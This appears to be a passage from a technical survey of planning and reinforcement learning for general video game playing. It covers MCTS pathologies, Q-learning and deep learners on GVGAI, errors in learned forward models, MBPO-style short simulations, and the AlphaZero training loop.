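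These results apply only in part to GVGAI's single-player games. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that an opponent can keep switching between replies, so the search must find an answer to each. In their model of such a game, search time grows exponentially with the depth of the critical moves. A single player can settle on any line that works, so search time depends only on the number of critical moves, provided that the moves in between make no difference. This helps little on the key-and-door level, because a wrong step anywhere along the shortest route delays the player.

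### Deciding worse with more search

A trap delays the search in finding the right answer. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, asked whether extra search can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, an effect researchers had found in minimax search in the 1980s.

In one set of artificial two-player games, every position is a win for one side. When the player to move can win, one move always keeps the win, and each of the other moves throws it away with a fixed probability called the critical rate. At a rate of 0 mistakes are impossible, and at a rate of 1 only one move keeps the win.

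With a critical rate of 1, UCT made worse decisions as its budget grew from 10 simulations towards 100,000. This happened with every exploration constant, number of moves per position and method of rating positions tested. At a critical rate of 0.9, the effect was strongest with many moves per position and a large exploration constant. At 0.5, it almost disappeared.

The case of two moves per position and a critical rate of 1 shows why. Two moves below the root, all the positions that follow the right first move are wins for the player, compared with half of those that follow the wrong one. Four moves below the root, the shares are 75% and 62.5%, and eight moves below it, they are 67.2% and 66.4%. UCT averages over all the positions in its tree, and as the tree grows, the positions where the difference is large become outnumbered by those where it has nearly vanished.

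Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that this can happen even if UCT is given the true value of every position it examines. But their theorem requires a very large exploration constant (more than 200,000 for a search of 10,000 nodes), which makes UCT expand the tree almost evenly. In the experiments, the effect appeared with much smaller constants, but the ratings of positions were imperfect.

It's unclear how much this matters in real games. Nguyen and Ramanujan used a strong chess program to estimate the critical rate of chess positions and found values above 0.9 in 40% to 50% of them. But chess mixes such positions with forgiving ones, while the artificial games keep the same rate throughout. UCT also showed few signs of the problem in an older family of artificial games. Nguyen and Ramanujan left real games to later work. In Nelson's experiment with GVGAI, the average win rate levelled off as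 the budget grew but did not fall, so a lack of reward within ten steps looks like the more common problem there.

### A value function at the cut-off

A planner with a horizon of H steps treats everything after the cut-off as worthless, or at best as equal to the current score. If it has a value function V, it can rate a simulation that ends in state s_H by

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H V(s_H)

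If V gives the true value of every state under optimal play, the best H-step plan by this measure starts with an optimal move for any H, because the last term already includes all the reward after step H.

On the key-and-door level with γ = 0.95, a simulation of ten correct steps ends 12 moves from the door, in a state worth 0.57. Discounting that value over the ten steps gives the simulation a rating of 0.34. If the agent instead walks in a circle for ten steps, the simulation ends where it began, in a state worth 0.34, and its rating is 0.20. Without V, both simulations would be rated 0.

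The same function removes the traps. At the start of the D-chain with D = 10, continuing is worth 1 and leaving is worth 0.9. In *SisterSaviour*, the value of having rescued a hostage includes the points for enemies the player can defeat later. In chess, the position immediately after a fatal move already has a value of −1.

Kearns and colleagues suggest replacing the zeros at the bottom of their tree with an estimated value function V, which doesn't have to be perfect. Their analysis shows how its errors shrink as the search gets deeper. In a game without chance, if V is wrong by at most e, the rating of any H-step plan is wrong by at most γ^H e. Stepping away from the key at the start wastes two moves and lowers the best achievable value from 0.341 to 0.307. A planner that looks one step ahead is sure to avoid this mistake if e is below about 0.017. For a complete ten-step search, the limit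 is about 0.028, because ten steps reduce the error by only 40%. These are worst-case figures, and an error that is the same in every state does no harm.

In chess, a good value estimate at the cut-off can save a great many rollouts. Ramanujan and colleagues replaced UCT's random rollouts with the hand-written position evaluation of the program GNU Chess. With only 50 simulations per move, this version scored 55% against ordinary UCT with 10,000, and with 1,000 it scored 96.5%. Yet even with 50,000, it was only about as strong as a minimax search two moves deep that used the same evaluation. UCT still averages the values it finds, which can hide the traps in chess.

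The GNU Chess evaluation relies on knowledge of chess, and no one can write such a formula in advance for a game nobody has seen. Computing the values by search requires the exponential amount of computation that the value function was meant to avoid. A program can work backwards through a table of all states if there are only 200 of them. With ten monsters on the level, the table would have up to 2 × 10²² entries, and the agent would visit almost none of them twice. The agent therefore has to estimate the values of unfamiliar states from those of similar states it has visited, which means fitting a function to experience.

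On the key-and-door level, almost all the returns in that experience are zero, so a function fitted to them is no better than having none. After the first lucky win, every state the player passed through on the way to the door has a positive return. If the agent keeps those returns, a simulation in the next episode needs only to reach one of those states to score more than zero.

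## Learning over many episodes without a simulator

A model-free learner improves over many episodes by playing the real game, without a forward model. Q-learning, a standard method of this kind, stores an estimate Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. This is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes a in s and plays as well as possible afterwards. (In the UCT formula, Q stood for an average of simulation results.)

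When action a takes the agent from s to s′ and earns a reward r, Q-learning applies the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and is set to 0 if the episode has ended. The expression in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and one that takes the latest move into account. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap the agent closes. During training, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it chooses an action at random, so that it keeps trying alternatives.

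### How a reward reaches the starting cell

On the key-and-door level, a state is the player's cell plus whether the player has the key. Every estimate starts at 0, with γ = 0.95 and α = 0.5. Until the agent first wins, every update leaves the estimates at 0 and the agent moves at random. It doesn't learn to avoid the pits, because falling into one earns 0, the same as every other move so far.

Suppose the player then wins by luck. Only the last move earns a reward, so only its estimate changes, from 0 to 0.5. The agent had already updated the move before it, when the next state's estimated value was still 0. In the next episode, that earlier move leads to a state with an estimated value of 0.5, so its own estimate rises to 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.24. If the player keeps winning by the same route, the estimates for the last four moves change as follows.

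| | Fourth-last move | Third-last move | Second-last move | Last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 win | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After 2 wins | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| After 3 wins | 0 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| After 4 wins | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Eventually | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |

The reward moves back one step per episode and reaches the starting cell on the 22nd win. The first estimate there is less than one ten-millionth, but the estimates for the other actions are still 0, so the agent now starts in the right direction. With more practice, the estimate approaches 0.34, the true value of the starting state.

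Each win makes the next one easier, because the player only has to reach by chance a state from which the agent already knows how to win. Losing episodes help too, because a move that leads to a state with a positive value gains value even if the player then dies through a random move. The pits also begin to affect the agent's choices, since a step into one is now worth less than the safe move beside it.

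An agent can learn faster by storing its moves and replaying them. If it replays the first winning episode from the last move to the first, every move on the route gets a positive estimate in one pass. But replay can't produce the first win, which still depends on luck.

### From a table to a network

To cope with unfamiliar states, a deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes the screen image and outputs one estimate per action. The update changes the network's weights, so it also affects the estimates for similar images. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the original Atari version shrank each image to 84 × 84 grey pixels and recorded only whether the score had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

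Advantage actor-critic (A2C), another common method, trains a policy together with a value function. It makes an action more likely if the result was better than the value function predicted, and it collects experience from several copies of the game at once.

### The GVGAI learning track

With only five minutes of practice per game, a simple Q-learning agent by Kamolwan Kunanusont won the 2017 edition. Perez-Liebana and colleagues give its settings as α = 0.05, γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1. With that discount factor, a win 22 moves away is worth less than 0.01, so the agent was poorly suited to distant rewards even with unlimited practice. YOLOBOT also entered, with a greedy rule in place of its tree search, and did badly. (An agent that learned an approximate forward model under the same rules later beat the winner, but remained far behind the best planners.)

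The 2018 edition had only two entries, both from the same group in Frankfurt, which trained them for 1,000 episodes per level. The winner used Sarsa, a variant of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the action the agent takes next instead of the best one. It was hardly better than random play. Its scores on the three test levels of one game totalled 7, against 6.9 for a random agent, and on those of another game −2, against −0.4.

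The organisers also tested sample deep learners and the planner OLETS, which had access to the forward model. These are the scores on the first game's test levels.

| | DQN | A2C | Random | OLETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 61.5 | 8.1 | −0.5 | 41.7 |
| Level 4 | −1 | −1 | 0.2 | 48.6 |
| Level 5 | 0.3 | −2 | −0.1 | 3.1 |

The DQN beat the planner on level 3, which closely resembles level 2, one of the two training levels. On the other two test levels, it did no better than chance. None of the deep-learning agents scored a point in the second game, and the organisers could not run them on the third because its levels have different screen sizes.

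### Planners and learners on eight games

Learners do much better on the levels they have practised. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI*, Torrado, Bontrager and colleagues (2018) trained three learners for a million frames on the first level of each of eight games. They compared the scores with planners' scores from an earlier study, using the best version of each type. The "refined DQN" below improves the basic network and its training in two ways.

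| | Genetic algorithm | MCTS | Iterated Width | DQN | Refined DQN | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Aliens* | 80.4 | 72.6 | 80.2 | 75 | 74 | 77 |
| *Wait for Breakfast* | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Frogs* | 1 | −0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Missile Command* | 2.6 | −3 | 6.8 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| *Seaquest* | 435 | 638.2 | 224.6 | 600 | 800 | 1,200 |
| *Boulder Dash* | 3.4 | 16.4 | 8.8 | 2.5 | 5 | 15.5 |
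| *Zelda* | 3.4 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 6 |
| *Superman* | 157 | 6,699 | 130.2 | 500 | 0 | 800 |

In six of the games, no learner beat the best planner, though one tied with it in *Wait for Breakfast*. Torrado and colleagues call this a comparison of apples and oranges. The learners had trained for hours on the same game they were scored on, while the planners had a forward model and no practice. A million frames of training is not much experience, however, since MCTS simulates about as many steps in one full-length episode.

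*Frogs* shows the same difficulty as the key-and-door level. Its only reward is at the far side of the road, which no learner reached, so the updates had no reward to pass back. *Wait for Breakfast* also rewards only the win, but the player can reach the right chair by chance, and the level hardly changes between episodes.

In *Seaquest*, A2C scored nearly twice as much as MCTS. The player steers a submarine and earns 1,000 points for bringing up four divers at once, but only one point for shooting an animal (Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana, 2020, *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*). A few lucky rescues could therefore account for much of A2C's lead. Torrado and colleagues found that the learning agents' results were very noisy and saw no sign that any agent had learned to chase the divers.

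### Misleading rewards

More training can lower a learner's score. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) trained A2C for five million frames on games with misleading rewards and ran six planners on the same levels. In *Flower*, a flower's value grows from 0 to 10 points while the player leaves it alone. As A2C learned to reach the flowers faster, it picked them earlier and its score fell. Its final average was 229 points, compared with 393 for the sample MCTS agent.

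The version of *Invest* in this experiment has three bankers, who take points and return more later. One turns 3 points into 5 after 30 ticks, while the others return more but take 60 or 90 ticks. At the start of training, the A2C agent often ran into all three by accident and scored fairly well. It then learned to avoid the two slower ones, because the loss is immediate and the return comes long after the move that earned it.

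All five trained agents settled on the same routine. The player pays the fastest banker, runs to a far corner, and waits there until the repayment arrives. The run takes about as long as the repayment, so the player's position tracks the elapsed time, and reaching the corner predicts the reward. Bontrager and colleagues compare this to the rituals of pigeons in a 1948 experiment that fed them regardless of what they did. Waiting next to the banker would have earned more, but the routine averaged 70 points. MCTS averaged 3.5, and only one planner, which scored 190, did better than A2C.

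In *WaferThinMints*, A2C scored lowest. It had to learn from earlier deaths that the tenth mint is fatal, and it was still improving when training stopped.

### Memorised levels and generated ones

The learners in these two studies trained and played on the same levels. Balla and colleagues trained three versions of A2C for 50 million frames on one or two levels of a game and then tested them on all five of the game's levels. In *Zelda*, the best agent won 82% and 90% of its plays on its two training levels and none on the other three. *Missile Command* involves no chance, so an agent can succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. Agents trained on the first two levels won at least 98% of their plays on those levels, but at most 2% on the next two.

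The choice of training levels made a large difference in *Seaquest*. After training on the first two levels, basic A2C won 70%, 15% and 10% of its plays on the three unseen levels. After training on the first and fourth, it won every play on all five levels, excluding one of three training runs, which failed. Divers appear five times as often on the fourth level, so the agent had more chances to discover what they are worth.

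In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained A2C on a new computer-generated level in every episode. An agent trained on a single *Zelda* level scored 7.0 out of 8 there, but did worse than random play on three of the four other human-made levels. At the highest difficulty, the generators can produce around 10²⁴ different levels, too many to memorise. The best agent trained on generated levels scored 4.5 out of a possible 6.9 on new ones. On the five human-made levels it scored between 0.9 and 3.7, well above random play but well below what an agent achieves on a level it has memorised.

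In *Frogs*, training on the hardest generated levels failed completely because the agent almost never reached the goal. Justesen and colleagues then started with the easiest levels, and raised the difficulty slightly after each win and lowered it after each loss. Easy *Frogs* levels are small, so random moves can reach the goal. The agent trained this way won 57% of its plays on new levels at full difficulty. It won none on the human-made levels, so it had learned to play the generator's levels, not *Frogs* in general. In *Boulder Dash*, agents died so early that the difficulty never rose above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

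### Recent results on unseen levels and games

Later agents have had much more practice, but they can still fail when a familiar game changes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered Atari games in ways meant to make them easier or leave their difficulty unchanged. People who had practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes did better on the altered version in 13 of 15 games. The most robust of the standard deep learners lost more than half its performance in ten of them, despite 200 million frames of training on the originals. In *Pong*, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, and agents had learned to judge the ball's height from the paddle, so they missed the ball when the paddle stood still.

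In some games, training on 200 levels is enough for an agent to beat random play on new levels. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained agents on eight games with generated levels, using PPO, a widely used relative of A2C. On 100 new levels, the agents clearly beat random play in five of the games. They did not in *Heist*, a maze in which the player needs keys to open locks. There they scored 2.9, and random play scored 3.2. Tripling the training to 25 million steps raised the *Heist* score to 6.9 on the training levels but did not change it on new levels.

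An agent's score also depends on how it chooses actions from its policy. In *Miner*, Keshari's agents averaged 5.9 on new levels when they sampled actions according to the policy's probabilities, but only 0.6, about half the score of random play, when they always took the most probable action. One likely reason is that an agent that always makes the same choice in a given state can repeat the same failing moves indefinitely.

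Keshari's agents trained for relatively few steps. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues trained PPO on Kinetix, a large family of generated physics tasks (*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, 2026). With standard settings, the agent stopped improving before ten billion steps because each update changed the policy too much based on too little data. With more than a million environments running in parallel, it kept improving up to a trillion steps, a million times as many as in Torrado and colleagues' comparison.

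Unseen games are harder than unseen levels because the rules change too. One approach is to start from experience of many other games. *NitroGen* (2026) describes a policy that imitates human players in 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. On games outside that collection, its success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a language model to use the record of earlier episodes kept in its input. The model can then improve at an unfamiliar task without changes to its weights. On unseen tasks, it matched GPT-5.2, a much larger OpenAI model.

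A learner can also start a new game with no prior knowledge if it gets enough tries. In the 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, the best AI system was StochasticGoose, a reinforcement learner with a convolutional network, an image-processing design also used in DQN. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that it scored 12.58%, while most human players finished their games. Each agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). For the full benchmark, the designers checked that a million random steps would not solve any level after the introductory one, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A learner that relies on random play for its first win would probably never get one on those later levels.

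## Planning with a simulator that is learned and partly wrong

When nobody supplies a forward model, a planner can infer one from earlier episodes. Every recorded move is a training example, made up of a state, an action, and the next state and reward. A learning algorithm fits a model M̂ to these examples, and the planner runs its simulations in M̂:

a = f(s, M̂, B, ξ)

Unlike a supplied model, the learned model M̂ can improve from one episode to the next because each episode adds examples. On the key-and-door level, a few falls into pits give the agent enough data to predict the next fall. But until the player has walked into the door with the key, the agent has no example of what happens there, so even an unlimited search in M̂ may not find the win.

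### How small errors add up

Suppose M̂ predicts the next state correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. A simulation of H steps is then entirely correct with probability 0.99^H, which is about 90% for 10 steps, 80% for the 22 moves to the door, and 61% for 50 steps. If M̂ is correct 95% of the time, these probabilities fall to 60%, 32% and 8%.

A learned simulator's errors are seldom independent. After one wrong prediction, the next starts from a wrong state, which may be unlike anything in the training examples. Some errors are harmless, though, such as a misplaced monster on the far side of the level.

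In a task with continuous states, such as the joint angles of a robot, what matters is how far the simulation drifts from the truth. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that after k steps the error is at most

ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

where ε is the largest error in a single step, and L is the largest factor by which one step of the real task can stretch the distance between two states. If L = 0.9, the error never exceeds 10ε. If L = 1.1, the limit is 16ε after 10 steps and about 1,164ε after 50. Actual errors can be much smaller. In a game with pits and keys, the formula is of little use, because a difference of one cell can decide whether the player lives.

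### Errors that look like rewards

A planner picks the actions with the best predicted results, so it tends to pick those whose results M̂ overestimates. Researchers call this model exploitation. Suppose M̂ wrongly predicts a win for 1% of random ten-step sequences. A planner that tries 48 sequences and follows the best one has a 38% chance of finding a false win. With 480 sequences, the chance is 99%, so a larger simulation budget makes the planner's choice worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that model exploitation may increase the more an agent plans in a flawed model.

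When the simulator wrongly predicts a win, MCTS averages that result with the other simulations of the same action. Averaging gives little protection if the agent adds a huge bonus for a win, as GVGAI's sample agent does.

When M̂ wrongly predicts a win, playing the action gives the agent an example that contradicts the prediction, and retraining on it can correct M̂. A false prediction of death can last longer, because the planner avoids the action and never collects the example that would correct it.

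### Shorter horizons for less accurate models

A planner whose model was learned from little data can do better with a shorter horizon, even with unlimited computing time. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) explained why in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They set the horizon through the planner's discount factor γ, which can be lower than the task's own factor, γ_eval. A factor of γ corresponds to a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for 0.99 and 2.5 for 0.6.

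Their explanation is overfitting, the tendency of a flexible method to fit the noise in a small sample. They hold the rewards fixed and count the policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0, only the policy that takes the largest immediate reward qualifies, barring ties. As γ rises, the count never falls, and for a task with 10 states and two actions it eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. The planner chooses the policy that does best in M̂, and with more candidates, that policy is more likely to rank first because of errors in M̂.

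With probability 1 − δ, the planner's loss compared with the best policy is at most

(γ_eval − γ) R / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) √( ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n )

where R is the largest possible reward, n is the number of examples for each action in each state, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The first term is the cost of neglecting later rewards, which falls as γ rises towards γ_eval. The second is the cost of errors in M̂, which rises with γ and falls with more data. The formula therefore favours an intermediate γ that increases with n. It is too loose to calculate that γ in practice. With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.6, the first term alone is 97.5R, and no policy can lose more than 100R.

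Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random tasks with 10 states, two actions and γ_eval = 0.99. They fitted models to datasets of 5 to 50 episodes, each with ten random moves. The best γ increased with the amount of data, but its average stayed below 0.65, which corresponds to a horizon of less than three steps.

They found a similar pattern when UCT had an accurate simulator but a limited number of simulations. An intermediate search depth worked best, and the best depth increased as the budget grew from 5,000 to 100,000 simulations. A small sample of simulations is a rough model of the task, so planning can overfit even when the simulator is perfect.

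The random tasks, however, suit a short horizon. Every action in every state earns an average reward between 0 and 1 and can lead to half of the states, so the effects of a choice soon fade. On the key-and-door level, a planner that looks only three steps ahead finds no reward until the player is almost at the door. Jiang, Singh and Tewari's *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* relates the loss from a short horizon to the structure of a task's rewards and transitions.

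An agent can use its own data to choose a horizon. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues split the recorded moves into three parts, planned in a model fitted to two parts, and scored the resulting policy in a model fitted to the third. Choosing γ this way did almost as well as using the best fixed value for each amount of data.

A value function at the cut-off can also reduce the conflict, because the planner then simulates only a few steps in M̂, so errors have little time to build up.

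### GVGAI planners with a noisy forward model

Pérez-Liébana, Samothrakis and colleagues tested how well six GVGAI agents cope with an inaccurate model in *Analyzing the Robustness of General Video Game Playing Agents*. They replaced 25% of the actions, each with a different, random one, in the forward model, in the real game, or in both. They ran each agent 500 times on each of four games. These are the average win rates, in percent.

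| | No noise | Model only | Game only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop MCTS | 82.5 | 83.1 | 68.5 | 74.8 |
| OLETS | 89.0 | 63.8 | 40.3 | 49.8 |
| YBCriber | 89.4 | 77.2 | 46.5 | 49.0 |
| YOLOBOT | 72.7 | 64.1 | 49.8 | 53.7 |
| Return42 | 81.6 | 38.5 | 34.0 | 50.7 |
| RHEA | 78.1 | 57.0 | 42.2 | 53.7 |

When only the model was noisy, MCTS's win rate did not fall, while Return42's fell by more than half. Pérez-Liébana and colleagues suggest that agents with simple scoring rules cope better, but RHEA used the same scoring rule as MCTS and its win rate fell by 21 percentage points. They also blame the best-first search in Return42 and YOLOBOT, but both agents are designed to use it in deterministic games, and all four test games involve chance.

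The way MCTS simulates is a more likely explanation. Its simulations are random after the first two moves or so, so replacing later actions with other random ones changes little. Noise in the first move mixes each action's average with the others'. With five actions, this shrinks the differences between the averages by about a third but keeps their order. RHEA evolved sequences of seven actions, and a simulation carries out all seven as written only 13% of the time. RHEA may therefore follow a sequence that did well because noise replaced a bad action.

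All six agents did worst when only the real game was noisy. Adding the same noise to the model helped them all, because their simulations then included the risk of a failed action. A planner whose model lacks that noise may lead the player right along the edge of a pit.

These results are weaker evidence about learned models than they seem. The noise was new in every simulation, so averaging could remove much of its effect. A learned model may make the same mistake every time it simulates a certain state, and averaging would not remove that mistake. The four games also offer frequent small rewards, and without noise the agents won three of them more than 90% of the time on average.

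### Forward models learned from GVGAI games

A player's character that stops at walls in one game will probably stop at walls in the next. Braylan and Miikkulainen (2016) used such similarities in *Object-Model Transfer in the General Video Game Domain*. For each type of object, they fitted simple statistical models that predict whether it will move, disappear or produce another object. The inputs include the player's action and the neighbouring objects. For a new game, the agent combined models from six earlier games with one fitted to the new game, giving more weight to models that matched its observations so far.

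After ten frames of a new game, the combined models predicted the player's character correctly 80% to 85% of the time on another level. Models fitted to the ten frames alone were correct 74% to 78% of the time. Even at 85% per step, a ten-step simulation would be correct at every step only about 20% of the time, if errors were independent.

Braylan and Miikkulainen used the models to look just one step ahead. In a maze with deadly spikes, the agent chose the action most likely to reach a new state or one it had not visited recently. After ten frames of training, the agent with transferred models visited between 13 and 46 more states than a random player, depending on the level, while the agent without transferred models did hardly better than random.

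After 100 frames, the two kinds of model were about equally accurate, but the agent with transferred models still explored more on average. Braylan and Miikkulainen suggest that the transferred models may predict deadly collisions better, since some of the earlier games contained such collisions. Average accuracy can hide this advantage because most predictions concern events that matter much less. Braylan and Miikkulainen did not test whether the models helped the agent win.

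In the 2017 learning track, YOLOBOT relied on a collision model that its developers had built. Perez-Liebana and colleagues report that the developers blamed this model for the agent's poor results. This is plausible, because YOLOBOT always moved towards a chosen object, and a wrong prediction about that object would send the player straight to it. But the agent also no longer had its tree search, so the collision model may not have been the only cause.

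The agent that later beat the track's winner learned its forward model as a set of rules with exceptions, such as "moving right shifts the player one cell, unless a wall is there". An earlier agent that used such rules won more than half of its *Camel Race* games within the first 100 ticks, while standard Q-learning never won in that time. According to Perez-Liebana and colleagues, the rule-based approach learns quickly, but deep learners overtake it given more time.

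Another approach predicts each cell of the level from the cells around it, so a level with 100 cells provides 100 training examples per tick. Lucas, Dockhorn and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *A Local Approach to Forward Model Learning*, using a game based on the Game of Life, a grid in which each cell's future depends only on its neighbours. They found that even models with significant errors could support good play. The paper also includes cases from *Aliens* and *Missile Command* in which the method fails. One likely reason is that an object's next move can depend on something that isn't visible in the surrounding cells, such as a timer.

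A later version, described in *Local Forward Model Learning for GVGAI Games* (2020), did better. Rolling-horizon evolution with a learned local model performed similarly to agents with the true model, except in one game that involves chance.

In *Neural Game Engine*, Bamford and Lucas (2020) trained a neural network on the screen images of ten deterministic GVGAI games. For many of the games, the network predicted every pixel and reward correctly, and it remained accurate on levels of other sizes. When one-step predictions are perfect, there is no error to compound, and a planner can simulate as far as its budget allows. A simulator written as code can also be exact, but a wrong rule causes an error every time that rule applies.

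### Short simulations from real states

Most neural models of more complex tasks are imperfect, so researchers limit how far the agent relies on them. One widely used method is model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which Janner, Fu and colleagues presented in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). MBPO uses the learned model M̂ to generate extra experience for training a policy, not to plan at the moment of acting.

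1. The agent plays the real task and stores the states it visits.
2. It trains several neural networks on this experience to predict the next state and reward.
3. It picks stored states at random and simulates a few steps from each, following its current policy.
4. It trains the policy on the simulated steps and returns to step 1.

Each simulation starts from a real state and runs for only a few steps, so errors have little time to build up. On the key-and-door level, one-step simulations would be enough to pass a reward back from the door to the starting cell, if the agent had won once and stored the states along the way. The updates that took Q-learning 22 winning episodes could then happen between two episodes.

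MBPO simulates each step with a network picked at random from a collection called an ensemble. This makes errors harder to exploit, because a reward that only one network predicts will often be missing when another is picked.

Returning to step 1 also matters because, as the policy changes, the agent reaches new states where M̂ may be wrong. New real experience in those states corrects M̂. Other researchers train the model on its own predictions so that it learns to continue accurately from a slightly wrong state.

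MBPO learned much faster than the model-free methods it was compared with. On a simulated four-legged robot, it did as well after 300,000 real steps as a strong model-free learner did after 3 million. On a one-legged hopping robot, the best results came from lengthening the simulations from 1 to 15 steps during training, but keeping them at one step preserved much of the benefit. Simulations of 200 steps gave worse results, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. Janner and colleagues found little sign of model exploitation with short simulations, and across their tasks the model tended to underestimate the policy's real rewards.

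### Simulations of several hundred steps

Recent methods allow much longer simulations by detecting where the model is unreliable. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) extends MBPO by adapting the length of each simulation to the model's uncertainty. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) removed the fixed limit in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Their agent, NEUBAY, learns only from recorded data. It trains 100 networks and stops a simulation when their predictions disagree more than they do anywhere in that data.

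In 21 of 23 tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, a quarter of NEUBAY's simulations lasted at least a certain number of steps, which ranged from 64 to 512 depending on the task. The networks also use layer normalisation, which rescales their internal signals and so limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. In the example Ni and colleagues show, predictions without it diverged after about ten steps.

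Stopping the simulations earlier made the results much worse. On 12 datasets of simulated walking and running robots, the average score fell from 80.1 with the standard rule to 22.5 when the agent stopped each simulation at a level of disagreement that 10% of the recorded moves exceed. Short simulations depend heavily on the value estimate at the cut-off. With γ = 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 95% after five steps, 53% after 64 and less than 1% after 512. NEUBAY's value estimates were far too high when simulations were short. The best simulation length therefore depends on whether the model or the value function is less accurate.

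Other recent results are less favourable to long simulations. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents with ordinary one-step models performed clearly worse as simulations grew from one step to five. Predicting the whole sequence at once avoided feeding each prediction into the next. *SkyJEPA* (2026) reports that errors grew more slowly for simulated quadrotor drones when the model predicted a compressed description of the state instead of the state itself. DeepMind's MuZero also searches using a compressed description, trained to predict only what the search needs.

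*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) still describes compounding error as a cause of failure in long simulations, especially when part of the state is hidden, several futures are possible, or small differences have abrupt effects. Many GVGAI games have several possible futures, abrupt effects from small differences, or both.

NEUBAY also did badly in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way to a goal. It scored 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best other method that used a learned model. Ni and colleagues attribute this to rare rewards, contacts that are hard to predict, and recorded data that covers too little of the task.

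## Training neural networks on the results of search

A planner with a short horizon needs a value function at the cut-off, and its own searches can supply the examples for training one. The usual method is a loop. The planner searches from the current state and tends to find a better action than a neural network would have picked alone. The network learns to imitate the search's choices and to predict how episodes end, and it then guides the next search. In the formula for a planner, the action now also depends on the network's weights θ:

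a = f(s, M, B, ξ; θ)

If the task comes with a simulator, θ is the only part that carries experience from one episode to the next.

### From Dyna to expert iteration

Richard Sutton's Dyna (1990) was an early method of storing the results of simulation. After each real move, a Dyna agent updates its value estimates and its learned model. It then picks some states it has visited, simulates a move from each, and applies the same update to the simulated results. MBPO uses the same approach with neural networks. In basic Dyna, each simulated move corrects one estimate by looking one step ahead, so the agent doesn't search.

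Expert iteration trains a network on the results of a full tree search. Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced it in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) and tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. MCTS finds a strong move for one position at a time, and the network generalises from those moves to other positions.

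Search results give the network much more precise feedback than game results do, because a search recommends a move for every position, while a lost game of Hex doesn't show which move was the mistake. Without training on human games, expert iteration, which trains networks on search results, clearly outperformed a version of REINFORCE, a model-free method that makes the moves of won games more likely. Tree search guided by the trained networks also beat MoHex 1.0, an established Hex program.

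### AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero applied the same loop to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). It had the rules of each game, and therefore an exact forward model, but no human games or strategy. It learned by playing against itself, starting with random weights.

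Its network takes a position s and returns two things: a probability p(a) for each move a, and a value v, which predicts the final result. The search uses both. It has no rollouts, so each simulation ends at the node it has just added, and v serves as the result. To move down the tree, the search picks the action with the highest score

U(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

P(s, a) is the probability the network gives to action a in state s. The other symbols mean the same as in UCT, except that Q(s, a) is 0 for an untried action and N(s) includes the visit that added s to the tree. Unlike UCT, this rule can leave an action untried for a long time if the network gives it a low probability.

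After 800 simulations, AlphaZero chooses its move with probabilities proportional to the visit counts at the root. When the game is over, every position in it becomes a training example. The training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

where z is the final result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and π(a) is the share of root visits that went to a. The sum runs over all moves. The first term is smallest when the network predicts the result correctly, and the second when its probabilities match the visit shares. ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and the small constant k discourages large ones.

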